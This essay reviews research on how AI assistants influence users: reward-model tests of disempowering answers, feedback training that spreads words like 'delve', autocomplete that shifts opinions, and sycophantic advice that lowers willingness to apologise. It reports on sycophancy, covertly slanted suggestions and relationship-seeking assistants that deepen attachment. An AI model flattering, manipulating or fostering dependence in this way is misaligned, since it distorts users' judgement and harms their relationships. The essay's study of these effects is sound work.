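High approval for risky conversations would matter most if training made such conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues tested whether it might, using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answer the reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers, they would be selected more often as the sets grew.

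The share of disempowering answers hardly changed, so training on this reward model would be unlikely to make Claude much worse in this respect, but it would not make Claude better either. The thumbs-up data had suggested a stronger push toward disempowering answers. A reward model trained only on thumbs-up might behave differently, but the researchers did not test one. Their classifier was also noisy and sometimes gave different grades to answers with no apparent difference.

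### Why risky conversations became more common

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp increase, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models. It continued over several months, whereas a change caused by the models alone should have appeared as soon as people began using them. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, and says of the increase that "we can't pinpoint why".

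A shift towards personal subjects explains at most part of this rise. Conversations on the six riskiest subjects became more common, but the share with moderate or severe potential also rose within those subjects. Signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or a major life disruption, also became much more frequent. The researchers doubt that users' lives became that much harder in a year. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles.

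Better models could even produce the increase in the share of risky conversations by failing less often. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If a new model cuts the complaints to 150, the total falls to 750, and the same 50 risky conversations rise from 5% to 6.7% of it.

Only some of these explanations involve an assistant changing its users. One that does is that people confide in Claude more because they have grown used to it. But if the rise on the chart occurred because different people are giving feedback, or because people complain less about failures, it isn't evidence of influence.

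### Following one person over time

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to follow the same people for months, and few of these records allow that. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation by itself, partly to protect privacy. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, they had to study the longer trend in rated conversations, which it keeps longer but which come from a small and changing group. Blevins and Chen and colleagues looked for adaptation within single conversations. Apple's researchers followed users for six months, but their records identified devices, so a family sharing a phone would count as one user.

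A developer with the necessary consent could learn more from a staggered release, giving a new model to a random half of its long-standing users a month before the rest and comparing each person's requests with their earlier ones. If requests became curter only among those with the new model, the model would be the likely cause, and new arrivals couldn't explain the change. The developer would also have to keep counting people who used the assistant less or left, to avoid the problem in Apple's averages.

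## Speech and writing: do people take up the assistant's style

During a conversation, users shift their wording only slightly towards ChatGPT's, but they could still carry its habits into their speech and writing elsewhere. The best-known possible example is "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used so often that many readers now take it as a sign of AI writing.

### Where the favourite words come from

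Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether feedback training causes models to overuse certain words. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base version of Llama 3.2, a small Meta model, and to a version with further training, and had each write the rest. Per million words, the base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times and "underscore" 4 times, while the further-trained version used them 51 and 125 times. Of 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI writing, 28 were more common in the further-trained version's text.

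Most of these words therefore become favourites after the first stage of training, though not necessarily because of ratings. To test whether raters prefer such words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries, since technology companies often hire annotators in the Global South. The participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts of about 100 words. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same research, but one had many of the words that Llama's later training had promoted and the other had few. Of the 4,039 ratings left after the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of these words.

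Training can greatly amplify such a slight preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. If a model starts out writing both kinds of abstract equally often, training raises the share of the favoured kind to 72% with β at 0.1, and to 87% with β at 0.05.

The preference itself is less certain. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. The paper reports the result of this second analysis as highly significant, but the test compares 52.4% with zero, when the relevant comparison is 50%. From the reported figures, 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a gap that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.13).

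The experiment also provides no direct evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward left out abstracts containing it or any of 20 other notorious words that readers had turned against. In an earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they had tested 201 people in India and found signs that participants disliked abstracts with "delve". Readers may also have disliked "nuanced", since people in the new experiment chose the word-rich abstract 46.6% of the time if it contained that word and 54.5% if it didn't. Annotators in 2022, who had not yet learned to associate these words with AI, may have felt differently.

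Researchers can only guess why annotators would like such words. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Others have proposed that "delve" is more common in the English of countries where annotators live, but follow-up work has not confirmed this.

### Markdown and the em dash

The em dash has a reputation similar to that of "delve". In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) traces models' use of it to markdown, a notation that marks headings, lists and bold type with plain symbols. Much of the well-organised text on the web is in markdown, where dashes mark boundaries between parts. On Freeburg's account, a model trained on this text learns to divide its answers the same way. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and bullet points but keeps the em dash, which is also ordinary punctuation. Annotators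 like text that looks organised, so feedback training strengthens the habit.

Freeburg had twelve models write essays on ten topics, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. The instruction removed nearly all the headings, lists and bold type, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, down from 10.6. Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.3 to 17, so a high rate does not prove that a model wrote a text.

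The measurements show that a model's use of em dashes depends heavily on the developer's later training. The base version of one Llama model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the version with later training used none. The rest of the account is untested. Freeburg did not compare models trained with and without markdown, or ask anyone to rate the same passage with and without dashes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences, so developers can evidently change the habit.

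### "Delve" in unscripted speech

A word may become more common in published text simply because AI wrote more of the text. Someone who pastes in a ChatGPT paragraph containing "delve" makes the word more common in writing without having adopted it. People can't paste text into spontaneous conversation, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They greatly enlarged the study in July 2026.

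The new version began with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. Software kept the episodes with at least two speakers and several exchanges. Human coders listened for hesitations, repetitions and corrections, and a classifier trained on their judgments then removed episodes that sounded scripted. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. To identify words typical of ChatGPT, the researchers had GPT models polish texts written by people and counted which words became more common.

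Word use drifts over the years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Yakura and colleagues instead used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words, to estimate how often people would have used "delve" without ChatGPT. They chose 100 words whose popularity had followed a similar path in the six years before ChatGPT's release, and weighted them to track "delve" as closely as possible. The mix's popularity after the release served as the estimate. They excluded close synonyms, which people might have replaced with "delve", and words that ChatGPT itself overuses or underuses.

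Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best match is 60% of one word and 40% of another. If these words later appear in 1.5% and 4% of episodes, the estimate for "delve" is

(0.6 × 1.5%) + (0.4 × 4%) = 2.5%

If "delve" actually appears in 3.6% of episodes, it is 44% above the estimate.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% interval 22% to 63%). As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, and none diverged as sharply from its own estimate.

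| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after release | "Delve" in the last six months recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All subjects | +9% | −35% |

The rise was largest where speakers were probably most familiar with AI writing, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. The later decline began around mid-2024, after the press and social media had made "delve" notorious and as newer models replaced GPT-3.5.

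Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their estimates, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" kept their gains when "delve" fell back.

The podcasts answer the objection about authorship only to the extent that they were unscripted. The classifier agreed with human coders about 90% of the time. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted, "delve" would have had to become more than five times as common in them to produce the whole 44% rise. This is possible, because GPT-3.5's revisions raised the odds of finding the word in a scientific abstract about 380-fold. The classifier was applied to the middle of each recording, so it could also have missed scripted introductions to spontaneous episodes. But scripts would also have to account for the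 increased use of many other words.

The podcasts also can't show where a speaker learned a word. Some may have picked it up from ChatGPT, and others from AI-written articles or from friends. The researchers didn't know which speakers used an assistant, so they have evidence of a change in a population but not in any particular person.

### Word fashions that began before ChatGPT

ChatGPT may also have picked up trends in vocabulary that were already under way. Juzek and Ward report that almost all the words that models overuse were becoming more common before language models arrived. They suggest that annotators, who tend to be young, may have favoured their own generation's vocabulary. If so, training would have sped up an ordinary change in the language.

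The synthetic control accounts for earlier trends because the comparison words had been following the same path. Yakura and colleagues also repeated their analysis using 28 earlier months as hypothetical release dates for ChatGPT. The favourite words showed almost no average acceleration after those dates, so a steady earlier trend is unlikely to explain the change after the real release.

A new topic can also make words more common. "Vaccine" surged in the podcasts in 2020 and 2021, and "prompt" rose after 2022 as people discussed how to use chatbots. "Meticulous" has no such link to the news, but some other words do. In a smaller study of 17 science and technology podcasts, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found that 20 words associated with AI had become about 23% more common overall, while their synonyms hardly changed. One of the clearest increases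 was for "align", which guests may have used more simply because they were talking about AI alignment.

That study took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022, so new shows can't explain its result. Longer episodes might partly explain it. The *Lex Fridman* podcast supplied 21% of the words before and 31% after, so one host's habits could have shifted the average. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure in the larger study, but only from about 30 uses to 50, too few for the rise to be statistically significant. "Realm" and "crucial", which AI assistants supposedly also favour, became less common.

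### Words kept after a short chat

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change a person's vocabulary. In a preregistered experiment, 496 people played twelve rounds of a picture game. In each round, a chatbot described one of six pictures in writing, and the participant picked out that picture and then described it aloud. The researchers had told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup", without the participants' knowledge, and had assigned the sets of words at random.

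During the game, people used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% if the chatbot had used its synonym. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58% and 23%. When they had to choose between the two labels for a picture, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 people had noticed the chatbot's choice of words.

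The words each person saw were chosen at random, so shared habits and older fashions cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence that people take words from a chatbot and use them afterwards. But the setting encouraged this, because the chatbot's words had just helped participants identify pictures, and the researchers asked them to describe new pictures for a future player. Participants also already knew both synonyms, so the chatbot changed which word came to mind first rather than teaching them a new one. The test came three minutes later, so it can't establish whether the effect would last until the next week.

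People may adopt names for things more readily than a way of speaking. In Derner and colleagues' map task, which was about as short as this game, a friendly chatbot had no clear effect on the style of users' messages.

### Why published writing is weaker evidence

Written text is far more plentiful than recorded talk, and it has changed more visibly. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center ran a detector on 490,000 English-language web pages collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last sample, 10% of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Only 10–15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's methodology, and these may not be typical of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT,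 presumably nearly all by mistake.

On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026. Oxford commas became 63% more common, and a set of typical AI words became more than twice as common. The pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but remained rare.

All of this could have happened without people changing how they write. Suppose AI wrote a third of the recent pages and people wrote the rest, using em dashes as often as in early 2023. The AI pages would then need about 22 em dashes per 10,000 words to bring the average up to 11.2. GPT-4.1 used 106 in Freeburg's essays, so people could even have cut back on em dashes while the average doubled.

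In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had a GPT model complete sentences from news stories and identified the 20 words it most overused in each language. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became 15.1% more common in real news on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages and declined in eight. In ten languages with records back to 2012, the increases after 2022 were larger than earlier shifts, so earlier trends explain only part of them. But reporters may have used AI to draft or edit the stories, so the figures don't show whether the reporters' own vocabulary changed.

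People's styles could also become more alike without their favouring the same words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) measured variation in writing complexity across more than 880,000 texts. After ChatGPT's release, this variation shrank among stories on Reddit, local news articles on Patch and computer science abstracts on the research-paper site arXiv. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, but they did so faster after the release.

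The monthly share of texts that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later falls in variety on Reddit and arXiv, but not on Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the model predicts each month from the previous 20, and the series has only 83 months.

Sourati and colleagues then had three language models polish 1,000 older texts from Reddit and 1,000 from arXiv. In most tests, this reduced variation in complexity, by 21–50% where the reduction was statistically significant. The meaning stayed much the same. AI editing can therefore make a collection of texts more uniform even if every writer's first draft is as distinctive as before.

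One of the researchers, Morteza Dehghani, said in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who don't use AI start writing more like it. The podcasts make this plausible, but his study did not follow such people. A better test would compare samples that the same people wrote by hand, under supervision, before and after they began using an assistant.

### Suggestions that move writers towards a Western style

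Some assistants suggest words while a person is writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared in grey after the cursor, and the writer could accept them with a single key.

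The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. The average similarity in meaning between pairs of texts from the two countries rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale with a maximum of 1. To find out which group's writing had shifted, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unaided texts from the other. AI moved Indians' writing toward Americans' unaided writing more than it moved Americans' writing toward Indians', although both shifts were small (effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12).

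A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which seldom mention anything obviously Indian or American, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with AI, so the program could detect little difference between the Indian and American ones.

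GPT-4o's suggestions also changed what people wrote about. Indians writing alone about Diwali, the festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who received suggestions wrote more about family gatherings and happiness. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi as a favourite food, but three of the 36 who received suggestions did. Three people are too few to show a general effect, and we can't tell whether they liked sushi or accepted the suggestion to finish sooner.

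Random assignment shows that the suggestions caused the differences in the texts. But about 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' texts came from GPT-4o, so the texts would have changed even if the writers had not. Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask anyone to write again without suggestions. If people who had used suggestions still wrote about Diwali in the same general terms without them, that would be evidence that they had taken up the style. Research on suggestions that change opinions has looked more closely at what stays with writers afterward.

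### Whether a changed vocabulary matters

Saying "boast" a little more often is a minor change in behaviour, and languages change all the time. Nothing in the podcast data suggests that speakers' tastes or values changed with their vocabulary. The choice of labels in the picture game comes closer to measuring taste, but preferring "mug" to "cup" a few minutes after a game is weak evidence of a person's taste.

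The loss of variety has clearer downsides, because the way people write carries information about them. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to infer writers' traits, including age, personality and politics, from their texts. After a language model had rewritten the texts, accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average, and the programs more often mistook writers for older people and Democrats. Some clues survived, including the link between negative emotional words and neuroticism, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study. Psychologists who look for signs of depression in a person's writing might miss some of them, but the same loss makes it harder for an employer or a government to profile people.

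Writers may also mind losing their own voice. In a 100-person experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants who relied heavily on a language model to write an essay felt that it was less creative and less in their own voice. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those who felt less attached to the essay may have relied on it more.

Yakura and colleagues raise the larger concern that associations and ways of thinking might spread from chatbots to people without their noticing, as words do. Their experiment didn't test this, and people may examine an opinion more carefully than a choice of word.

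The later history of "delve" suggests that people can resist an influence once they recognise it. Speakers began to avoid the word, and when GPT-5 revises scientific abstracts, it uses "delve" less than the original authors did. If annotators now mark down such words, as the ratings for "nuanced" hint, then people whose preferences were changed by assistants are already supplying the next ratings and pushing models away from the old style. People don't resist less conspicuous words in this way. Podcast speakers still use "meticulous" more than they once did, and 97% of the people in the picture game didn't notice whose words they were using.

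## Experiments with people: opinions, tastes and conduct towards others

Researchers can rarely tell from collections of speech and writing who used an assistant, or what those people would have said without one. Experiments avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to different assistants, or to none. What an experiment shows about feedback training depends on what the researchers vary. If one group talks to a flattering assistant and another to a frank one, a later difference between the groups comes from the assistant's behaviour, which ratings can shape. But when both groups talk to the same assistant and only one believes it is a machine, the difference comes from people's ideas about machines, and would probably appear however the assistant had been trained.

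Even in the first kind of experiment, researchers usually make an assistant flattering or opinionated by giving it written instructions, which is quicker than training it. The results show how the behaviour affects people, but we need other evidence to establish whether ratings produce the behaviour.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to answer a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had help from GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favorable to social media for one group and critical of it for the other. The task took about six minutes.

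People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to take its side in any given sentence. The assistant wrote some of these sentences, but participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Haste also explains part of the effect, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds but still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

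In a survey after the writing task, 35% of those who had written alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had argued for it. Psychologists often express such a difference as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Here d was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. A d of 0.22 means that a random person who used the favourable assistant has about a 56% chance of being more favourable than a random person who wrote alone, where 50% would mean no effect. This is a small shift in any one person's opinion, but a large one for a task that took six minutes.

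Few participants noticed the assistant's slant or its influence on them. Even when it argued against their view, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

The researchers asked people about their earlier opinions only at the end, to avoid committing them to a position, but the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too. The comparison between groups is still valid because the assistants were assigned at random. However, the experiment can't show whether the assistant changed the minds of people who disagreed or mostly strengthened the views of people who already partly agreed.

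### Opinions measured weeks before, and warnings that failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others addressed this problem in one of two later experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new arguments alone don't account for the shift. However, people may have paid less attention to the list, which they could skim, than to suggestions that appeared mid-sentence.

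About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too. Comparing them with the group who wrote alone could be misleading, because they chose to refuse. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant tended to accept fewer suggestions. If that happened here, those who accepted none would have started out less favourable to testing than average, and the comparison would understate their shift.

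In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the positions the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone did not.

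The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. Most participants denied that the assistant had affected their thinking, and people who don't feel influenced may see nothing to correct. The team now wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each suggestion.

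*Reactive Writers* (2026), which includes the logs of 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, offers a plausible explanation for why refusing a suggestion doesn't protect the writer. Writers stopped searching their memories for ideas and began evaluating and elaborating on what the assistant suggested. Someone who rejects a sentence about the benefits of testing has still thought about those benefits. Williams-Ceci mentions a similar explanation, that one side's arguments come to mind more easily, and two others. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish among these explanations, and they didn't test whether the new attitudes lasted.

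The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended view, and few commercial products would favor one side of a public question so consistently. With a single instruction at the start, GPT-3's suggestions followed writers who argued strongly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a second instruction just before the latest sentence. Without such instructions, an assistant may be more likely to help people argue for what they already think.

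### Agreement after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this kind of support in conversations about personal conflicts. They first measured how often eleven models endorse what users have done or plan to do. Across 3,027 requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community had said yes. They endorsed 47% of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

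The rates for the advice requests and the harmful actions are based only on replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For the 3,027 advice requests, that left a median of 885 replies per model, so the 87% describes the minority of cases in which a model took sides. On the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero by construction, and any disagreement with the forum counts as sycophancy, even if it is reasonable. The models are also dated. The tests ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to the preprint of the same name by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

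Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either justified their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite. The table shows the average score for participants who received agreeable replies minus the average for the others, on scales from 1 to 7.

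| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair combines apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, the agreeable version lowered it by about 10%. The reported percentages imply that the average was still slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical person remained somewhat willing to make amends. In messages to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

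A friendly tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. This supports the distinction between sycophancy and warmth, at least for these outcomes, and suggests that making an assistant sound more neutral would not help. When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less than a reply supposedly from a person, but it influenced them just as much. The effect therefore comes from what the adviser says, and an equally agreeable friend might have the same effect.

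The experiments can't show how much of the gap was due to agreement, because they had no neutral adviser for comparison; participants often took neutral replies as approval. Agreeable replies may have made people more stubborn, disapproving replies may have made them more contrite, or both. In the live chat, the disapproving version also condemned people whatever they had done, and nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined dilemmas are clearer on this point, because the Reddit community had found the person in the wrong.

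The same limitation affects the finding that people prefer sycophantic assistants. Participants rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more, and in the live chat were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. But the alternative was an adviser that called their behaviour unacceptable. Even an assistant that morally condemned its users for eight turns was rated only about half a point lower in quality on a seven-point scale. A frank but fair assistant might lose less, or nothing. However, feedback training can enlarge a small average preference, as the earlier example of the brisk and warm replies showed, and the high approval of risky conversations in Claude's records also suggests this.

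### Agreement and overconfidence

In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Agreeable chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as heavily biased.

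The team also separated the effects of validating the user and offering facts that favour one side, which flattering assistants usually do together. The one-sided facts accounted for the stronger opinions, and the validation accounted for people's enjoyment. If that holds generally, removing every compliment from an assistant could make it less enjoyable without making it any less polarising, and an assistant could be kind to people while still giving them both sides.

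Cheng and colleagues similarly found that participants overlooked bias, often describing the assistant that echoed them as objective, fair or honest. In one experiment, those who considered the adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by it. People who ask a friend for support know roughly what to expect, but people who think an assistant is neutral treat the same support as evidence that they are right.

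All of these effects appeared within minutes, and none of the experiments followed people for long afterwards. Feeling in the right about last month's argument is a judgement about one event. Showing that people had come to value being right over keeping their friends would require more evidence, such as a change in how they handled a later quarrel without consulting an assistant.

### Wanting an assistant more without liking it more

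Saying that one would use an assistant again is also different from coming to want it. Addiction researchers separate wanting, the pull towards something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that have long stopped being enjoyable. In the live-chat experiment, people liked the agreeable assistant better and expressed a stronger wish to return. Researchers have to follow users for weeks to see one change without the other.

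In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The amount of use mattered more than the assigned format or topics. Gu, Chen and colleagues note in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that people who used the assistant more were more emotionally dependent on it and reported socialising less with others.

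But participants chose how much to chat. Someone with few friends has more time and more reason to talk to ChatGPT, so isolation could have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people better or worse off than four weeks without it. It did assign voices and topics at random, which allows conclusions about their effects, and these were mixed and mostly modest.

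Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to studying what people want in trials with about 3,500 people, including month-long use. They varied how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with the user by adjusting the model's internal activity, which gives finer control than written instructions. The relationship-seeking assistants were appealing at first. Their appeal faded over the month, but signs of attachment grew, as did people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers detected no benefit to users' emotional or social health. Appeal and attachment were highest with moderately relationship-seeking assistants.

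People came to want these assistants more while enjoying them less, and they were no better off. This is the best evidence that an assistant's manner can change, over weeks, what people seek out. The researchers varied that manner directly, so the change can't be an effect of talking to machines in general. The evidence doesn't show whether the attachment lasts once people no longer have the assistant, or whether it would lead someone to prefer an assistant's company to a friend's.

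The result also matters for the choice of user feedback, because a thumbs-up mostly measures how much people like a product, while return visits measure something closer to how much they want it. In the fourth week of such a trial, a developer who trained on ratings could find that users liked the product less, while one who selected models by return visits could see a success.

Longer use can also benefit people. Gu and colleagues cite a two-week randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot built to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, in which users' symptoms of depression fell more than those of people who only received information. They also cite an experiment in which a chatbot in the role of a health coach led people to choose more sustainable food than chatbots in other roles did. The food study is one of the few to vary an assistant's character and then observe a choice unrelated to AI.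 People's taste in food may not have changed, however, since they could have chosen the sustainable food because a coach had just been talking to them.

### The proposal that habits leak

People also carry habits from one setting into another. Someone who recycles at work, for instance, is more likely to recycle at home. Gu and colleagues (2026) propose that habits formed with assistants carry over in the same way, and call this "norm leakage". Their proposal reverses an older idea in psychology, that people treat computers as social beings and apply human manners to them. In their account, users learn that an assistant answers a bare command as readily as a polite request, never takes offence and never needs an apology. Users practise this style many times a day, and some of it then appears in how they speak to and judge other people.

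Sycophancy would make the problem worse. Users of an articulate and capable assistant that seldom disagrees could come to expect the same of colleagues and find ordinary disagreement irritating. Training on these users' approving ratings would then make the assistant even more deferential.

Gu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that most of the evidence covers short-term effects, that messaging apps had already made people brief, and that some users may practise patience with an assistant instead. Their evidence that users have adopted a more commanding style with language models is weaker than they suggest. They cite the podcast research by Yakura and colleagues, which measured vocabulary rather than courtesy, and a 2015 comparison of human and chatbot conversations. The Amazon messages described earlier are better evidence that people are less polite to machines,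 but those people were blunt from the start and hadn't learned it from the chatbot's compliance.

*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* also questions whether rudeness to an assistant leads to rudeness to people. Insulting an assistant hurts no one, so the concern depends on people failing to separate how they treat machines from how they treat each other, and it is unclear whether they fail to do so. Most adults, for example, can shout at a car that won't start without becoming ruder to their passengers.

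### Harsher judgements after two and a half minutes

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) tested for such a spillover. Across two experiments, 1,261 people each spent two and a half minutes inventing a funny caption for a photograph with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but only some participants were aware it was an AI, while the others believed it was a person called Alex. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", which another person, Taylor, had supposedly written.

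Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor lower (d = 0.24). This means that a random person from the AI group has about a 57% chance of giving a lower rating than a random person from the other group. The second experiment found the same gap for ratings that Taylor would see and a slightly smaller one (d = 0.21) for ratings that only the researchers would see. During the first task, participants who thought their partner was an AI had already written messages that were more demanding, less warm and treated the partner more as a tool. Their messages were not measurably less polite, so the study doesn't support the worry that people lose their manners.

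GPT-4 played both partners, so its training can't explain the gap. The study tests the effect of believing one is talking to a machine. A more deferential assistant might have increased the effect, but Tey and colleagues didn't vary deference.

It's also uncertain whether talking to an AI made anyone harsher. Every group worked with a partner before rating the caption, so working with a friendly "Alex" may have made people kinder instead. The AI group may also have had higher standards because they asked their partner for more captions. A separate panel found no difference in the captions' average quality, but the best of six jokes is usually funnier than the best of three, even if the average is the same. Finally, GPT-4 was told to write more like a person when it played Alex, which could have made Taylor's misspelt joke seem more normal. Using several captions, some of them well written,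 would help to settle this.

The effect might also disappear quickly, since people rated the caption immediately after the chat. Tey and colleagues suggest that a pause before evaluating someone's work might remove it.

### Cooperation with the next person

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) measured conduct in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player gains more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. In two experiments, 4,171 Americans played ten rounds with a simple program and then ten with a real person. The researchers told half of the participants that the program was human.

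People who thought their first partner was a bot cooperated less with it and with the real person afterwards, even after the researchers allowed for how they had played at first. The odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first experiment and 0.74 times as high in the second. For someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time, that means cooperating about 42% and 53% of the time, respectively.

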